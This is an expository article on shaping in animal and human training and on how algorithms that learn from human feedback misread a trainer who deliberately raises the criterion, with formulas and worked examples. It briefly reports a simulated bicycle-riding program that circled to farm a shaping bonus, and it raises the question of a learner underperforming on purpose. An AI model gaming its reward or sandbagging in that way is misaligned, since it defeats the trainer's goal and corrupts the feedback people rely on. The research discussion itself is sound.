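# Learning from human trainers who deliberately change what they reward

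## Shaping, human feedback and the assumption of a fixed standard

Shaping is a method of training in which the trainer rewards rough attempts at first and then requires better ones, step by step. Suppose a trainer wants a dog to turn a full circle to the left. Dogs seldom do this unprompted, so waiting for a full circle before giving any food could take a long time. Instead, the trainer starts by rewarding any turn to the left. Once the dog turns left readily, the trainer rewards only turns of at least half a circle, and later only a full circle. The criterion is the standard a behaviour must meet at a given moment to earn the reward. In this example, the criterion changes twice while the goal stays the same.

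People also train machines this way, using button presses, ratings and choices instead of food. But many of the algorithms that learn from this feedback assume that a trainer has one fixed standard and sometimes makes mistakes in applying it. Under that assumption, a trainer who rewards a quarter-turn on Monday but not on Tuesday must have made a mistake on one of the two days.

### Reward, extinction and shaping

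Psychologists define a reward by its effect. In *How to Teach Animals* (1951), B. F. Skinner gave lay readers the basic rule that reinforcing a behaviour makes an animal more likely to repeat it. Delaying the reward by even a second destroys much of its effect, so Skinner advised pairing food with the click of a toy "cricket" until the click itself worked as a reward. Extinction is the reverse process, in which the trainer stops rewarding a behaviour and it declines.

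Shaping uses both. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, a 2020 paper on animal training, gives the usual definition, "the differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response". Put plainly, the trainer rewards some attempts and ignores others, and the attempts that count come closer and closer to the target. Skinner's own example is nearly the circling dog. The reader picks a horizontal line on the far wall, rewards the dog whenever its head rises above the line, waits until this happens often, and then picks a higher line. With the head well up, the reader begins rewarding turns to the right, and ends with a dog doing a kind of dance step. Skinner also warned against haste, since a trainer who withholds reward for too long may lose the behaviour already won and have to go back for it. (Percentile schedules, which set the criterion from the learner's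 own recent attempts, are one later answer to the problem of pace.)

In *The World's First Look at Shaping*, Peterson (2001) says Skinner had probably never trained a dog this way when he published the instructions. A writer for *LOOK* magazine doubted them, brought along a young Dalmatian called Agnes, and asked Skinner to make her run up the wall. Skinner fixed horizontal stripes to the wall, rewarded jumps to higher and higher stripes, and had Agnes running up it within 20 minutes. Peterson attributes some of this to luck, because Dalmatians jump a lot anyway. The stripes may also have helped by showing Agnes where to aim. Skinner meant them as a guide for his own eye, but Peterson thinks, from the photographs, that she was jumping at them. Most learners find out only whether an attempt earned the reward, and have to guess what the standard was.

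*Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior*, a 2023 paper on how to automate shaping, explains that trainers work in stages because random exploration almost never produces a long sequence of actions in the right order, whatever learning rule the animal uses. If a trick has five steps and the animal hits on each by chance one time in ten, it will perform the whole trick about once in 100,000 tries. A trainer who teaches the steps one after another needs only about ten tries to see each new step for the first time. The same paper describes a trainer who rewards a dog for rolling until it rolls consistently, then stops rewarding the roll alone and rewards the dog only when it fetches something afterward.

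### How machines learn from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Its policy is how likely it currently is to take each available action in each situation. The reward function is the rule that turns what happened into a score. Designers commonly write a stationary reward function, one that stays the same throughout training, as Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. With a fixed function, "the best policy" has a definite meaning. But for many tasks, judging performance is easier than writing a reward function, and a person can supply the feedback instead.

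The most direct form of human feedback is live approval or disapproval of single actions. In TAMER, a system from 2009, a person watches the program act and signals good or bad. The program fits a function to all the feedback so far by minimizing squared error, then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. When a person judges the same action many times in the same situation, the best fit is the average of those judgments.

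Another system, Advise, counts labels. Let $\Delta$ be the number of times the trainer has called an action right minus the number of times the trainer has called it wrong, and let $C$ be the probability that any single label is correct. The probability that the action is a good one is then

$$P = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

$C$ is the trainer's reliability. With $C = 0.8$, one "right" label gives a probability of 0.8, and a surplus of three gives about 0.985. The formula does not depend on the order of the labels, so five "rights" followed by two "wrongs" count the same as those seven labels shuffled.

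Ratings carry more detail than a yes or no. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) uses data from an earlier system in which a person watches a program learn and continuously rates it on a scale from −1 to 1. A model trained on those ratings supplies the reward after the person leaves.

Comparisons require less of the judge, who only has to see two stretches of behaviour and say which is better. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2017 system that showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and needed human judgments on as little as 1% of the program's actions. Developers of language models use the same idea in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human judgments of its output. Usually, people compare answers, and developers fit a reward model to their choices, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

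Machine-learning researchers use "reward shaping" to mean something different from behavioural shaping, as Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The designer adds a hint to the task's own reward and trains the program on the sum, but still judges the result by the task reward alone. A badly chosen hint can backfire. In a well-known case from 1998, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle got a bonus for progress towards its destination, and learned to ride in circles to collect it. The hint can stay fixed throughout training, so reward shaping need not involve a rising criterion. Bahrpeyma treats feedback from a human observer as shaping in the original, behavioural sense, which is the sense that applies to the dog.

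### One rule plus random error

TAMER, Advise and the standard reward models behind RLHF have a picture of the trainer in common. In its simplest form it is

$$h_t = f(x_t) + e_t,$$

where $x_t$ is what the learner did on attempt $t$, $h_t$ is the feedback, $f$ is the trainer's rule and $e_t$ is a random error that averages out to zero. The errors are called noise. The important detail is that $f$ has no $t$ attached to it: the rule on the thousandth attempt is the rule on the first. A learner built on this assumption is a stationary learner.

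For comparisons the noise takes a slightly different form. If the reward model gives two clips total scores $R_1$ and $R_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

If two options have equal scores, a person is equally likely to choose either one. If the scores differ by 2, the person has about an 88% chance of choosing the higher-scored option. In this model, people often err on close calls and rarely on easy ones, but the scores behind their choices don't change. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) identifies the same premise at the centre of RLHF, that people can give stable judgments of a model's behaviour on the spot.

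Designers have good reasons to assume a fixed standard. Human judgments are expensive and scarce. If the rule is fixed, a label from the first minute is as informative as one from the last, so designers can pool them all. Errors in opposite directions then cancel, and the average of 100 independent judgments has a tenth of the standard deviation of a single one. For a trainer with settled views and a learner that is already fairly competent, the assumption may be close to true.

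Learning can suffer when the assumption of a fixed standard fails. Zhang and colleagues report a 2011 experiment in which a program treated a person's button presses directly as reward. It learned useful policies while the feedback was consistent and did worse as the feedback became inconsistent, or "less stationary" in the survey's words. That term covers both a careless trainer and one who has raised the standard, though the two require very different responses. Touretzky and Saksida (1997), in *Operant conditioning in Skinnerbots*, had already listed shifting reinforcement contingencies (changes in what earns a reward) among the features of animal training that simple reinforcement learning lacked.

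Ji and Chen run into the same difficulty with live ratings. Their data come from 50 people who each guided programs through a bowling game, a treasure hunt and a game of hide and seek for five or ten minutes apiece. Ji and Chen propose that people reward "trying" early on but later expect the program to get somewhere, so the same wandering earns a good mark at first and a bad one afterwards. They call this inconsistency. The proposal is plausible, but their evidence for it is thin. They mapped the clips so that similar ones lay close together, coloured each by its rating, and found very different ratings side by side. But the colours don't show when each rating was given, and careless rating would produce much the same pattern. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) provides better evidence that feedback depends on how the learner has been behaving, having tested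 this in an experiment.

Their remedy assumes a fixed standard only over very short periods. They compare ratings only within a window of ten consecutive clips, about five seconds of play, reasoning that nobody's standard changes much in that time. Each window yields 45 pairs, and two ratings that differ by less than 5% of the full range count as a tie. A trainer can therefore become stricter over ten minutes and mark everything down without spoiling the data. But all the pairs still train one reward model, so the method copes less well with a trainer who reverses the order of two behaviours.

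### Four explanations for a missing reward

Suppose the dog makes ten quarter-turns and gets food for every one. Then it makes five more and gets nothing. The dog sees only this record, and at least four different trainers could have produced it.

One trainer made five random errors, either looking away or reaching for the food too late. A quarter-turn still deserves a reward and will probably get one next time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, treats such mistakes as label noise. It lists "annotator drift", in which labels change over time, as a separate problem with its own remedies, such as calibration tasks and periodic audits.

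Another trainer's standard drifted: the trainer got used to quarter-turns and stopped being impressed by them, without ever deciding to ask for more. Skinner describes a similar case in the home, where a busy mother fails to answer her child's quiet requests and responds only when the child raises its voice. She gets used to the new volume, and then only a still louder call gets her attention. Step by step she trains the child to shout, as if someone had assigned her the task. The child can't distinguish this from deliberate shaping, because the criterion rises steadily in one direction. But the mother has no target, and would be horrified by the one her behaviour implies.

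A trainer may also change their mind about the goal, deciding, for example, that they would rather the dog bow than circle. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) models users this way, with preferences that stay fixed between a limited number of abrupt switches. A program that never uses feedback given after it has acted cannot detect a switch, and its expected mistakes grow in proportion to the length of the interaction. A program that does use such feedback makes at most one mistake per switch, provided the user's requests are otherwise unambiguous. However, this result assumes that the program treats unexpected feedback as evidence of what the user wants now, which would mislead it if the user gave that feedback by mistake.

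It is hard to tell how often people really change their minds, even with careful measurement. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked just over 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the pairs across three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult. Some participants seemed to have simplified how they decided over the sessions, while others seemed to waver at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a considered change of view and ignore the effects of tiredness, but they concede that the two are hard to tell apart from choices alone.

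Only the last trainer is shaping. They wanted a full circle from the start, they were attentive, and their taste and goal never changed. They stopped rewarding quarter-turns because the dog had mastered them.

The dog's best response depends on which trainer it has, because that determines what the ten early rewards are worth as evidence. If the five misses were errors, the early rewards are as reliable as any other evidence and outweigh them. If the trainer's taste has drifted, the early rewards are becoming outdated, and if the goal has changed, they point towards something the trainer no longer wants. Under shaping, they correctly showed that the dog should turn left, but not that a quarter-turn was enough. A learner that averages them with the misses may settle for quarter-turns, while one that discards them loses its best clue to the direction of the goal.

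Real trainers mix these cases, and someone working towards a full circle can still fumble the food. This leaves open when a learner will mistake a planned change for inconsistency, and how it can infer a changing criterion.

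## How trainers decide when to raise the criterion

A learner can only infer rules it can represent, so to recognize a rising criterion, it needs a model of how trainers raise one. Many trainers rely on intuition. Others follow a timetable, raise the criterion by a set amount after each success, or calculate it from the learner's latest attempts. These methods produce different patterns of rewarded and unrewarded attempts.

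Berardi, Lan and colleagues explain in *Empirically validating a computational model of automatic behavior shaping* (2025) that a trainer who raises the criterion too slowly keeps rewarding behaviour that falls short of the target, which makes that behaviour more common. A trainer who raises it too fast gives the learner too little reward to learn from.

Rewards can quickly become rare as the trainer raises the criterion. Suppose the circling dog's turns are normally distributed, with a mean of 90 degrees and a standard deviation of 30. If the trainer requires at least 90 degrees, half of the turns earn food. At 120 degrees, about one in six does. At 180 degrees, a half-circle, only about one in 740 does, and the dog will probably give up long before it makes one. Staying at 90 degrees is also risky, because the trainer makes progress by rewarding the occasional big turn, and a dog that has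 long been fed for quarter-turns has little reason to make one.

Berardi and colleagues describe the timing of criterion changes as an art that coaches and counsellors master. Relying on a trainer's judgment works for teaching a dog to turn in a circle, but it makes shaping hard to study. Raising the criterion changes which responses earn a reward and also reduces how many do, so if the animal's behaviour then changes, either could be the cause. In *Percentile Reinforcement*, Platt (1973) described a family of procedures that separate these two effects by basing the criterion on the learner's recent behaviour. An experimenter can then control how often the learner is rewarded while still being selective about which responses earn a reward.

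### The percentile schedule

In a percentile schedule, the trainer keeps a record of the learner's last $m$ responses and ranks them from worst to best. The next response earns a reward if it beats the one at rank $k$. The new response then goes into the record, the oldest one drops out, and the trainer ranks them again. The chance of a reward is

$$w = 1 - \frac{k}{m+1}.$$

With $m = 19$ and $k = 10$, the response to beat is the median of the last 19, and $w = 1 - 10/20 = 0.5$. If the median of the dog's last 19 turns is 60 degrees, a 70-degree turn earns food. If the median has risen to 240 degrees a month later, a 70-degree turn earns nothing, but about half of the dog's turns still earn food.

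The denominator is $m+1$ because the last $m$ responses divide the scale into $m+1$ gaps: one below the worst response, one above the best, and the rest in between. If the learner is neither improving nor getting worse, and no two responses tie, the next response is equally likely to fall into any gap. There are $k$ gaps below the response at rank $k$, so the chance of missing the reward is $k/(m+1)$. Dividing by $m$ instead would give a large error when the record is short. For example, with $m = 2$ and $k = 2$, the next response has to beat both of the previous ones. The last of three equally matched responses is the best a third of the time, which matches the formula, whereas dividing by $m$ would put the chance of reward at zero.

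A trainer usually chooses $w$ and $m$, then calculates the rank, $k = (m+1)(1-w)$. With 19 responses on record, a new response must beat the second-worst of them to earn a reward if $w$ is a generous 0.9, or the second-best if $w$ is a strict 0.1.

Ties need their own rule because many responses are measured in whole numbers, such as a count of lever presses. In *Response acquisition* (1993), Galbicka, Kautz and Jagers settled close ties by chance, with probability $w$. An animal that did exactly the same thing every time would still be rewarded at the usual rate, but at random, and this is the one case where the trainer's feedback really is noisy.

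Galbicka's primer *Shaping in the 21st century* (1994) recommended using these schedules outside the laboratory to make treatment consistent across trainers while adjusting it to each learner. Two trainers who agree on $w$ and $m$, and on what counts as better, will set the same criterion for the same learner. Galbicka also thought that trainers could learn something about shaping from the formal rule even in situations where nobody could run it. Trainers who work by eye don't rank the last 19 attempts, so the schedule is at best an idealized picture of what they do, but it does capture a habit many of them have of judging an attempt against the learner's recent ones.

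### A reward rate that hardly moves

With $x_t$ for the response and $h_t$ for the feedback, as before, the whole schedule fits on one line:

$$h_t = 1 \text{ if } x_t > c_t, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

where the criterion $c_t$ is the $k$-th lowest of the previous $m$ responses. Ties aside, this trainer makes no random errors. The rule doesn't change over time either, since $k$ and $m$ stay the same from the first attempt to the last. But the feedback depends on the learner's recent history as well as on the current response. A stationary learner, with its single function $f(x_t)$ plus noise, has no way to represent that, however much data it collects.

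Under a fixed standard, a learner that improves earns rewards more often. The percentile schedule also removes this sign of progress. With $w = 0.5$, the dog earns food for about half of its turns, both as a beginner and when it has nearly mastered the circle, so it can infer almost nothing about its progress from the overall rate of reward. It can still learn from which turns earn food, because at any given stage the bigger ones do.

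The rate of reward does depend slightly on how fast the learner is improving, though not on how good it has become. The formula assumes that the learner isn't improving. When it is, its recorded responses are on average worse than its current ones, so the criterion is slightly too easy. Suppose the responses follow a bell curve and the learner improves by one standard deviation every 50 responses. With 19 responses on record, the average one is ten responses old, so the criterion trails by about a fifth of a standard deviation and the chance of reward rises from 50% to about 58%. It stays there for as long as the learner keeps improving at that pace, whether it is a novice or close to expert.

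Galbicka and colleagues showed that rats can learn when the criterion depends on their own recent performance. Each of their 30 rats could press a left lever any number of times, then end the trial with a single press on a right lever. At first, food followed a third of the trials at random, and the rats averaged about three left presses before switching. The experimenters then set a target of 12 left presses. A run of left presses earned food if it was closer to 12 than about two-thirds of the runs on the same side of 12 in the previous 24 trials. The chance of food per trial stayed at about a third, though it dipped slightly for some rats as they neared the target. In about 20 sessions the average run rose to just over ten presses, and 29 of the 30 rats got close to the target.

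Each pellet now took roughly three times as many presses. Most rats pressed faster, but seldom fast enough to compensate, and the typical rat got food about half as often as before. Galbicka and colleagues described the situation this way: "Prosperity remains ever around the corner, yet never appears". A rat guided by the total amount of food it received would have gone back to short runs, but only one did. The others responded to the immediate odds, since a slightly longer run was more likely to bring food right away.

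Individual rats differed a good deal. One made almost nothing but minimal runs for about 15 sessions before it began to change. Rats whose runs had varied more beforehand tended to get halfway to the target sooner. Among those that got there reasonably quickly, the correlation between variability and time taken was about −0.5. This fits the idea that a trainer needs variation to select from. However, greater variability didn't help the rats settle close to 12, and the more variable rats took longer to succeed on the strictest measure.

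The criterion in this experiment also went down. When one rat's runs became shorter for a while, the runs that earned it food became shorter as well. When a rat overshot 12, shorter runs were the ones closer to the target, so food began to favour them, and some rats swung back and forth around 12 for many sessions. A learner that expected criteria only to rise would misread both events. (It is a separate question whether a cleverer animal would perform badly on purpose to keep the criterion low.)

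### Choosing the memory and the strictness

Choosing how many responses to keep on record, $m$, involves a trade-off. With a short record, the trainer can only adjust the probability that a response meets the criterion in coarse steps of $1/(m+1)$. Setting that probability to one in three, for example, takes a record of at least two responses. A longer record allows finer steps but includes older behaviour that the learner no longer shows. Galbicka and colleagues kept 24 trials on record in sessions of up to 100, so a full session replaced the whole record about four times.

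Athens, Vollmer and St Peter Pipkin (2007), in *Shaping academic task engagement with percentile schedules*, varied $m$ while using the schedule to lengthen the time that four students stayed engaged with a task. They found the schedule most effective with a relatively large $m$. Four students is a very small sample, and the best $m$ surely depends on how quickly behaviour changes. Besides the finer scale, a plausible reason for the result is that a longer record means more frequent rewards for a learner who is improving. If the learner in the earlier example, who gains one standard deviation every 50 responses, has 99 responses on record instead of 19, the criterion trails by a full standard deviation and the chance of reward is about 84% instead of 58%.

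Other evidence suggests that a generous criterion does little harm. *Dissecting the Percentile Schedule Equation* (Milyko, 2011) had college students do a simple computer task with $w$ set at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. When good responses earned a reward, the two more generous settings did about equally well on speed, accuracy and steadiness, and better than the strict one. This is a little surprising for $w = 0.9$, where a response only had to be better than the worst tenth of recent ones. Apparently it is enough to withhold reward from the worst responses. In a second experiment, which used negative reinforcement (escape from something unpleasant instead of a reward), the 0.9 setting again produced this pattern.

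Researchers have since extended the method to monkeys. In *Percentile schedules to shape touchscreen response locations in cynomolgus macaques* (2026), monkeys touched a screen with an invisible target, and only the reward for each touch indicated where it was. Over five experiments, the schedule moved touches towards or away from the target, worked with horizontal and vertical distance separately, and guided the monkeys to new random locations. Makar had reported a similar series of five experiments in a master's thesis, *Use of a spatial percentile schedule to shape responding in cynomolgus macaques* (2012), and concluded that the effect of memory size needed more work.

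In one of the 2026 experiments, which bears directly on the problem of telling trainers apart, the experimenters switched halfway through each session from rewarding touches close to the target to rewarding distant ones, or the reverse. This corresponds to the earlier case of a trainer who changes their mind about the goal. With a fixed standard, a monkey that had learned to touch the right place would suddenly get almost no rewards, which is a strong hint that something has changed. With a percentile schedule that counts half of the recent touches as good, the switch makes the other half count instead, so rewards keep coming about as often as before. The monkeys' touches still followed the schedule, so they must have detected the change from which touches earned a reward.

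### How fast to tighten

A percentile schedule moves the criterion at the learner's pace. Many trainers instead plan the size and timing of the steps. *Computational Model for Behavior Shaping as an Adaptive Health Intervention Strategy* (Berardi, Carretero-González and colleagues, 2018) compares such plans in a simulation. The simulated animal has a stock of 100 possible behaviours, each a whole number from 0 to 1,000, and performs one at a time. After a reward, it refills its stock mainly with near copies of what it just did; otherwise, it refills the stock by copying behaviours from it at random. The target is any number from 495 to 505.

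One version of the trainer rewarded only the target from the start. Others first rewarded a range about twice as wide, then narrowed it in one or more steps. After about 50 time steps, every narrowing plan produced more of the target behaviour than the target-only trainer, averaged over 5,000 runs each. Narrowing in three steps worked better than two, and two better than one, so the researchers then tested narrowing the range along smooth curves. Narrowing quickly at first gave the best results early in a run, while narrowing at a constant rate did better later.

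Berardi and colleagues then tried three of these curves on people. In the 2025 experiment, they asked 54 undergraduates to find a hidden circle on a blank screen by clicking. A pleasant tone followed each click that landed close enough, and a harsh one followed each miss. At first, "close enough" meant within 400 pixels of the centre. After each success the limit shrank, and after ten successes it reached 100 pixels, the edge of the target itself. Nobody told the students about the shrinking. The limit after $n$ rewards was

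$$r(n) = 400 - 300\,\frac{1 - e^{bn}}{1 - e^{10b}}.$$

Most of the narrowing happens early when $b$ is −0.3 and late when $b$ is 0.3. As $b$ approaches zero, the limit shrinks by an even 30 pixels per reward. Every student did 15 trials with each curve, in random order. A trial ended after ten clicks in a row inside the target, or after 50 clicks in all.

| Narrowing | Limit after five rewards | A click 300 pixels off centre starts to miss | Mean clicks per trial |
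|---|---|---|---|
| Fast early | 155 pixels | after 2 rewards | 23.4 |
| Even | 250 pixels | after 4 rewards | 25.5 |
| Slow early | 345 pixels | after 7 rewards | 27.3 |

Fast early narrowing took about 14% fewer clicks than slow early narrowing. Click counts varied widely, with a standard deviation of about ten for each curve, but the study was large enough for the ranking to be clear. Fast narrowing probably helped because a pleasant tone is more informative when the limit is tight. A success within 155 pixels nearly reveals the answer, whereas one within 400 pixels still leaves a large part of the screen to search.

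The experiment had no group without shaping, so it can rank the three ways of tightening the criterion but can't show that any of them beats rewarding only the target. The case for shaping here rests on the simulation and some arithmetic. A random click had about a 24% chance of landing within 400 pixels of the target's centre, but only a 1.5% chance of hitting the target. Random clicking would therefore take 66 attempts on average to hit the target, more than a trial allowed. But people don't click randomly, and the layout made the target easier to find. The full 400-pixel circle had to fit on a screen 1,080 pixels high, so the target's centre always lay in a band 280 pixels high across the middle. A student who noticed this during the 45 trials could have ignored most of the screen and might have done quite well without shaping.

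Fast tightening was also safer in this experiment than it would be in many others, because the limit moved only after a success and so never tightened on a student who was failing. Under a timetable, the requirement rises even after a failure. For example, Berardi and colleagues suggest that a programme for smokers might raise the smoke-free time needed for a reward by 30 minutes a day in the first week. A smoker who relapsed on the second day would still face a higher requirement on the third. The researchers acknowledge that neither their simulation nor their experiment can respond to such setbacks, and say that future versions of the model must do so.

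Older work with pigeons partly supports them. In *Shaping the location of a pigeon's peck*, Eckerman, Hienz and colleagues (1980) gave grain for pecks at particular places on a surface ten inches wide, and moved those places back and forth to shift where the birds pecked. Steps of every size from half an inch to three inches worked, and larger steps shifted the pecking further, which supports taking larger steps. But rapid steps did only about as well as slower ones, so the study gives no evidence that speed itself helps, and it did not compare early with late tightening. The pigeons also faced a harder change than the students did, because they had to leave a place that had earned grain when the rewarded place moved, while a student's click on the target earned the pleasant tone throughout a trial and only near misses lost their value.

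## How a stationary learner mistakes a raised criterion for inconsistency

When the rewarded place moves, a pigeon's record of rewards seems to contradict itself. The same happens when a trainer raises a criterion. Suppose a trainer teaching a dog to circle rewards a half-turn 40 times, then requires a three-quarter turn and never rewards a half-turn again. A stationary learner, which assumes the criterion never changes, mistakes this change for inconsistency. In fact, the trainer correctly rewarded half-turns under the old criterion and correctly withheld rewards for them under the new one.

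### Averaging the rewards

The simplest learner estimates the chance that a half-turn earns a reward, and assumes that this chance never changes. Suppose it begins with a uniform prior, meaning that it treats every chance between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After 40 rewards and then $n$ misses, its estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{41}{42+n}.$$

The estimate starts at 0.98 and takes 40 misses to fall to one half, which is the estimate for any action the learner has never tried. A learner that always picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore make 40 unrewarded half-turns before the estimate for a three-quarter turn is equally high. If the dog happens to make one three-quarter turn and gets food for it, the estimate for that action rises to two thirds, but the estimate for the half-turn stays higher until its 20th miss.

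With this prior, the trainer always has to withhold as many rewards as they gave earlier. If they rewarded the half-turn 200 times before moving on, they will have to withhold 200 rewards, so thorough training at one stage makes the next stage harder.

Another common learner moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. With a step of 0.1 and a starting estimate of 1, the estimate after $n$ misses is $0.9^n$, which is 0.53 after six misses and 0.48 after seven, whether the trainer gave 40 rewards beforehand or 4,000. The drawback is that the estimate never settles, even under a fixed standard. It is only about as precise as an average of the last 19 attempts, however many the learner has made.

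The constant-step learner quickly stops making half-turns, but it doesn't learn what to do instead. Seven unrewarded half-turns lower the value of a half-turn without raising the value of a larger turn, so the dog has no more reason to turn further than to sit or bow.

The averaging learner also ignores the order of the results, because an average is the same in any order, even though order is the best clue that something has changed. Here, 40 rewards are followed by only five failures, but a random shuffle of those 45 results would put all five failures last about once in 1.2 million times. Learners that estimate volatility can use the order to detect the change.

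A learner that ignores time still has this problem even if it stores more than the average. *GAINS* (2026) describes a method for training robots whose human operators take over when something is going wrong. Operators step in at different moments in similar situations because they react late or judge differently. The method learns the whole distribution of outcomes, not just the mean, and absorbs this variation without identifying its cause. That makes sense for a tired operator, but if an operator has deliberately become stricter, the old tolerance and the new strictness would look like a wide spread of outcomes. In the dog's case, 40 rewards and 40 misses have the same distribution as 80 coin flips that came out even.

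### Counting approvals and disapprovals

Advise, the label-counting algorithm, responds to the same data in a different way. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, who designed it, assume that the trainer knows the right answer and that noise sometimes corrupts the message on its way to the learner. With $C$ again for the trainer's reliability and $\Delta$ for the surplus of approvals over disapprovals, their formula for the probability $P$ that an action is right is easier to follow as odds:

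$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta}.$$

With $C = 0.8$, each "right" multiplies the odds that a half-turn is right by four, and each "wrong" divides them by four. After 40 approvals, the odds are about $10^{24}$ to 1. Suppose the trainer now calls every half-turn "wrong". The table compares the probability that a half-turn is right under Advise with the estimated chance of a reward under the two learners above.

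| Half-turns since the criterion rose | Average | Constant step of 0.1 | Advise, $C = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 | above 0.999 |
| 7 | 0.84 | 0.48 | above 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.12 | above 0.999 |
| 37 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.985 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.500 |
| 43 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.015 |

The average declines gradually, while the Advise probability hardly changes for 37 disapprovals and then drops sharply over the next six. A different value of $C$ wouldn't make the drop happen earlier, because the odds are even when $\Delta$ is zero for any $C$ above one half. A higher $C$ only makes the drop more sudden.

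When approvals and disapprovals are equal, the formula gives the same answer as it would with no labels, so the trainer's 80 correct labels have no effect. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, point out that when many actions have balanced labels, the algorithm behaves almost exactly like Q-learning, a standard method that learns from the task's own score.

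The model fits these labels badly. A trainer with a reliability of 0.8 should make about 16 errors in 80 labels. But under the model the trainer made 40, all in the second half of the record if a half-turn is right, or all in the first half if it is wrong. Neither is remotely plausible for a trainer who errs at random one time in five. The formula only compares these two possibilities with each other, so it gives even odds and no sign that both might be wrong.

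So far the trainer has called each half-turn "wrong", but someone who is shaping a behaviour often withholds approval by staying silent. Advise does not update on silence, so $\Delta$ stays at 40 and the odds at $10^{24}$ to 1, however many half-turns the trainer ignores. The full algorithm multiplies the feedback probabilities by those from the learner's own experience of the task, but the evidence from that experience would have to be overwhelming to outweigh such odds.

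A designer who treats silence as a label has to decide which label it stands for. Cederborg and colleagues tested this with 26 people, who judged the moves in recorded games of Pac-Man. They gave no label about 30% of the time. Treating silence as approval helped the learner more than treating it as disapproval, even when participants had been told that the program would count silence as disapproval. This was partly because the moves in the videos were better than random, so approval was a better default guess than disapproval.

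The same choice would backfire with a trainer who is shaping, because every ignored half-turn would count as another approval. After 40 of them, $\Delta$ would be 80. Cederborg and colleagues found that Advise works well with human teachers (it scored higher with their labels than with a simulated teacher's), but they had no occasion to see this problem. Their participants watched recordings of the experimenters' play and never saw the learner improve, so they had little reason to raise the criterion.

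### Estimating the trainer's reliability

Griffith and colleagues suspected that a fixed $C$ might not be enough for real people, and proposed estimating it during training. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) had one simulated robot advise another on cleaning a table, and note in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* that several mistakes in a row by the adviser can slow learning, so it helps if the learner can recognize a bad adviser. But a raised criterion also looks to the learner like several mistakes in a row.

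Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extended Advise to estimate the reliability of each trainer. For a single action, with $h^+$ approvals and $h^-$ disapprovals, the estimate is

$$C = \frac{P_1 h^+ + P_0 h^-}{h^+ + h^-},$$

where $P_1$ is the current probability that the action is right and $P_0 = 1 - P_1$ is the probability that it is wrong. This is the expected share of labels that were correct. The algorithm uses $C$ to update $P_1$, uses the new $P_1$ to update $C$, and repeats until the numbers settle.

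Suppose the learner is nearly certain after 40 approvals that a half-turn is right. Ten disapprovals then reduce the trainer's estimated reliability to 40/50, or 0.8, and 20 reduce it to about 0.67. After 40 disapprovals, the two kinds of label are equally common, so the estimate is exactly 0.5 whatever $P_1$ is, which is no better than chance, even though the trainer has made no mistakes.

The damage goes beyond half-turns, because the algorithm combines the estimates for separate actions into one reliability per trainer. A label multiplies the odds by $C/(1-C)$, which is 4 when $C$ is 0.8, 2 when it is two thirds, and 1 when it is one half. Suppose the dog now makes its first three-quarter turn, and the trainer calls it "right". This is the most useful label of the session, but at $C = 0.5$ it leaves the odds unchanged. Labels for other tricks lose weight too. If the trainer has also given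 80 consistent labels for sitting, and the two tricks count equally, the overall estimate is 0.75. Each label for sitting then multiplies the odds by only 3, although the trainer never changed the criterion for sitting.

A learner that underestimates the reliability of its feedback can fail to benefit from it. Griffith and colleagues generated labels that were correct 80% of the time and gave them to a learner that assumed they were correct only 55% of the time. It did about as well as a learner with no feedback.

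The effect of shaping can be derived from the formulas, but Yamagata and colleagues did not test it. They simulated eight trainers with reliabilities between 0.2 and 0.9, and each trainer's reliability and idea of the right action stayed fixed. The learner's estimates of all eight reliabilities converged on the true values, and it did better than a learner that assumed a reliability of 0.8 for everyone. It could even use the least reliable trainers, because once it knows that a trainer is wrong 80% of the time, that trainer's feedback is as informative as feedback that is right 80% of the time.

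At each update, the method reduces the weight of its old reliability estimate by 2%, in case a trainer's reliability changes. But it never reduces the counts of approvals and disapprovals, and the estimate for half-turns depends on those counts. Recalculating it from 40 approvals and 40 disapprovals still gives 0.5.

If the disapprovals continue, the estimated reliability recovers, but only because the learner wrongly treats the 40 original rewards as mistakes. After 120 disapprovals, the learner is certain that a half-turn is wrong, and the formula gives a reliability of 120/160, or 0.75. The learner has stopped making half-turns, but it has also discarded the evidence that turning left was a good start.

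A strong initial assumption that trainers are reliable limits the damage. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start each trainer as if they had already given 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones. After the 40 approvals and 40 disapprovals, the estimated reliability is 130/180, or about 0.72, so a label for a three-quarter turn still multiplies the odds by about 2.6, compared with almost 14 just before the trainer raised the criterion.

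The same algorithm chooses which actions to ask the trainer about, and favours those it is most uncertain of. Balanced labels make a half-turn look as uncertain as an action with no labels. Unless the learner's own experience has resolved that uncertainty, the algorithm would keep asking about half-turns, which the trainer has already labelled 80 times. Erskine and colleagues also used simulated trainers, each with one fixed reliability, so their experiments could not reveal this problem.

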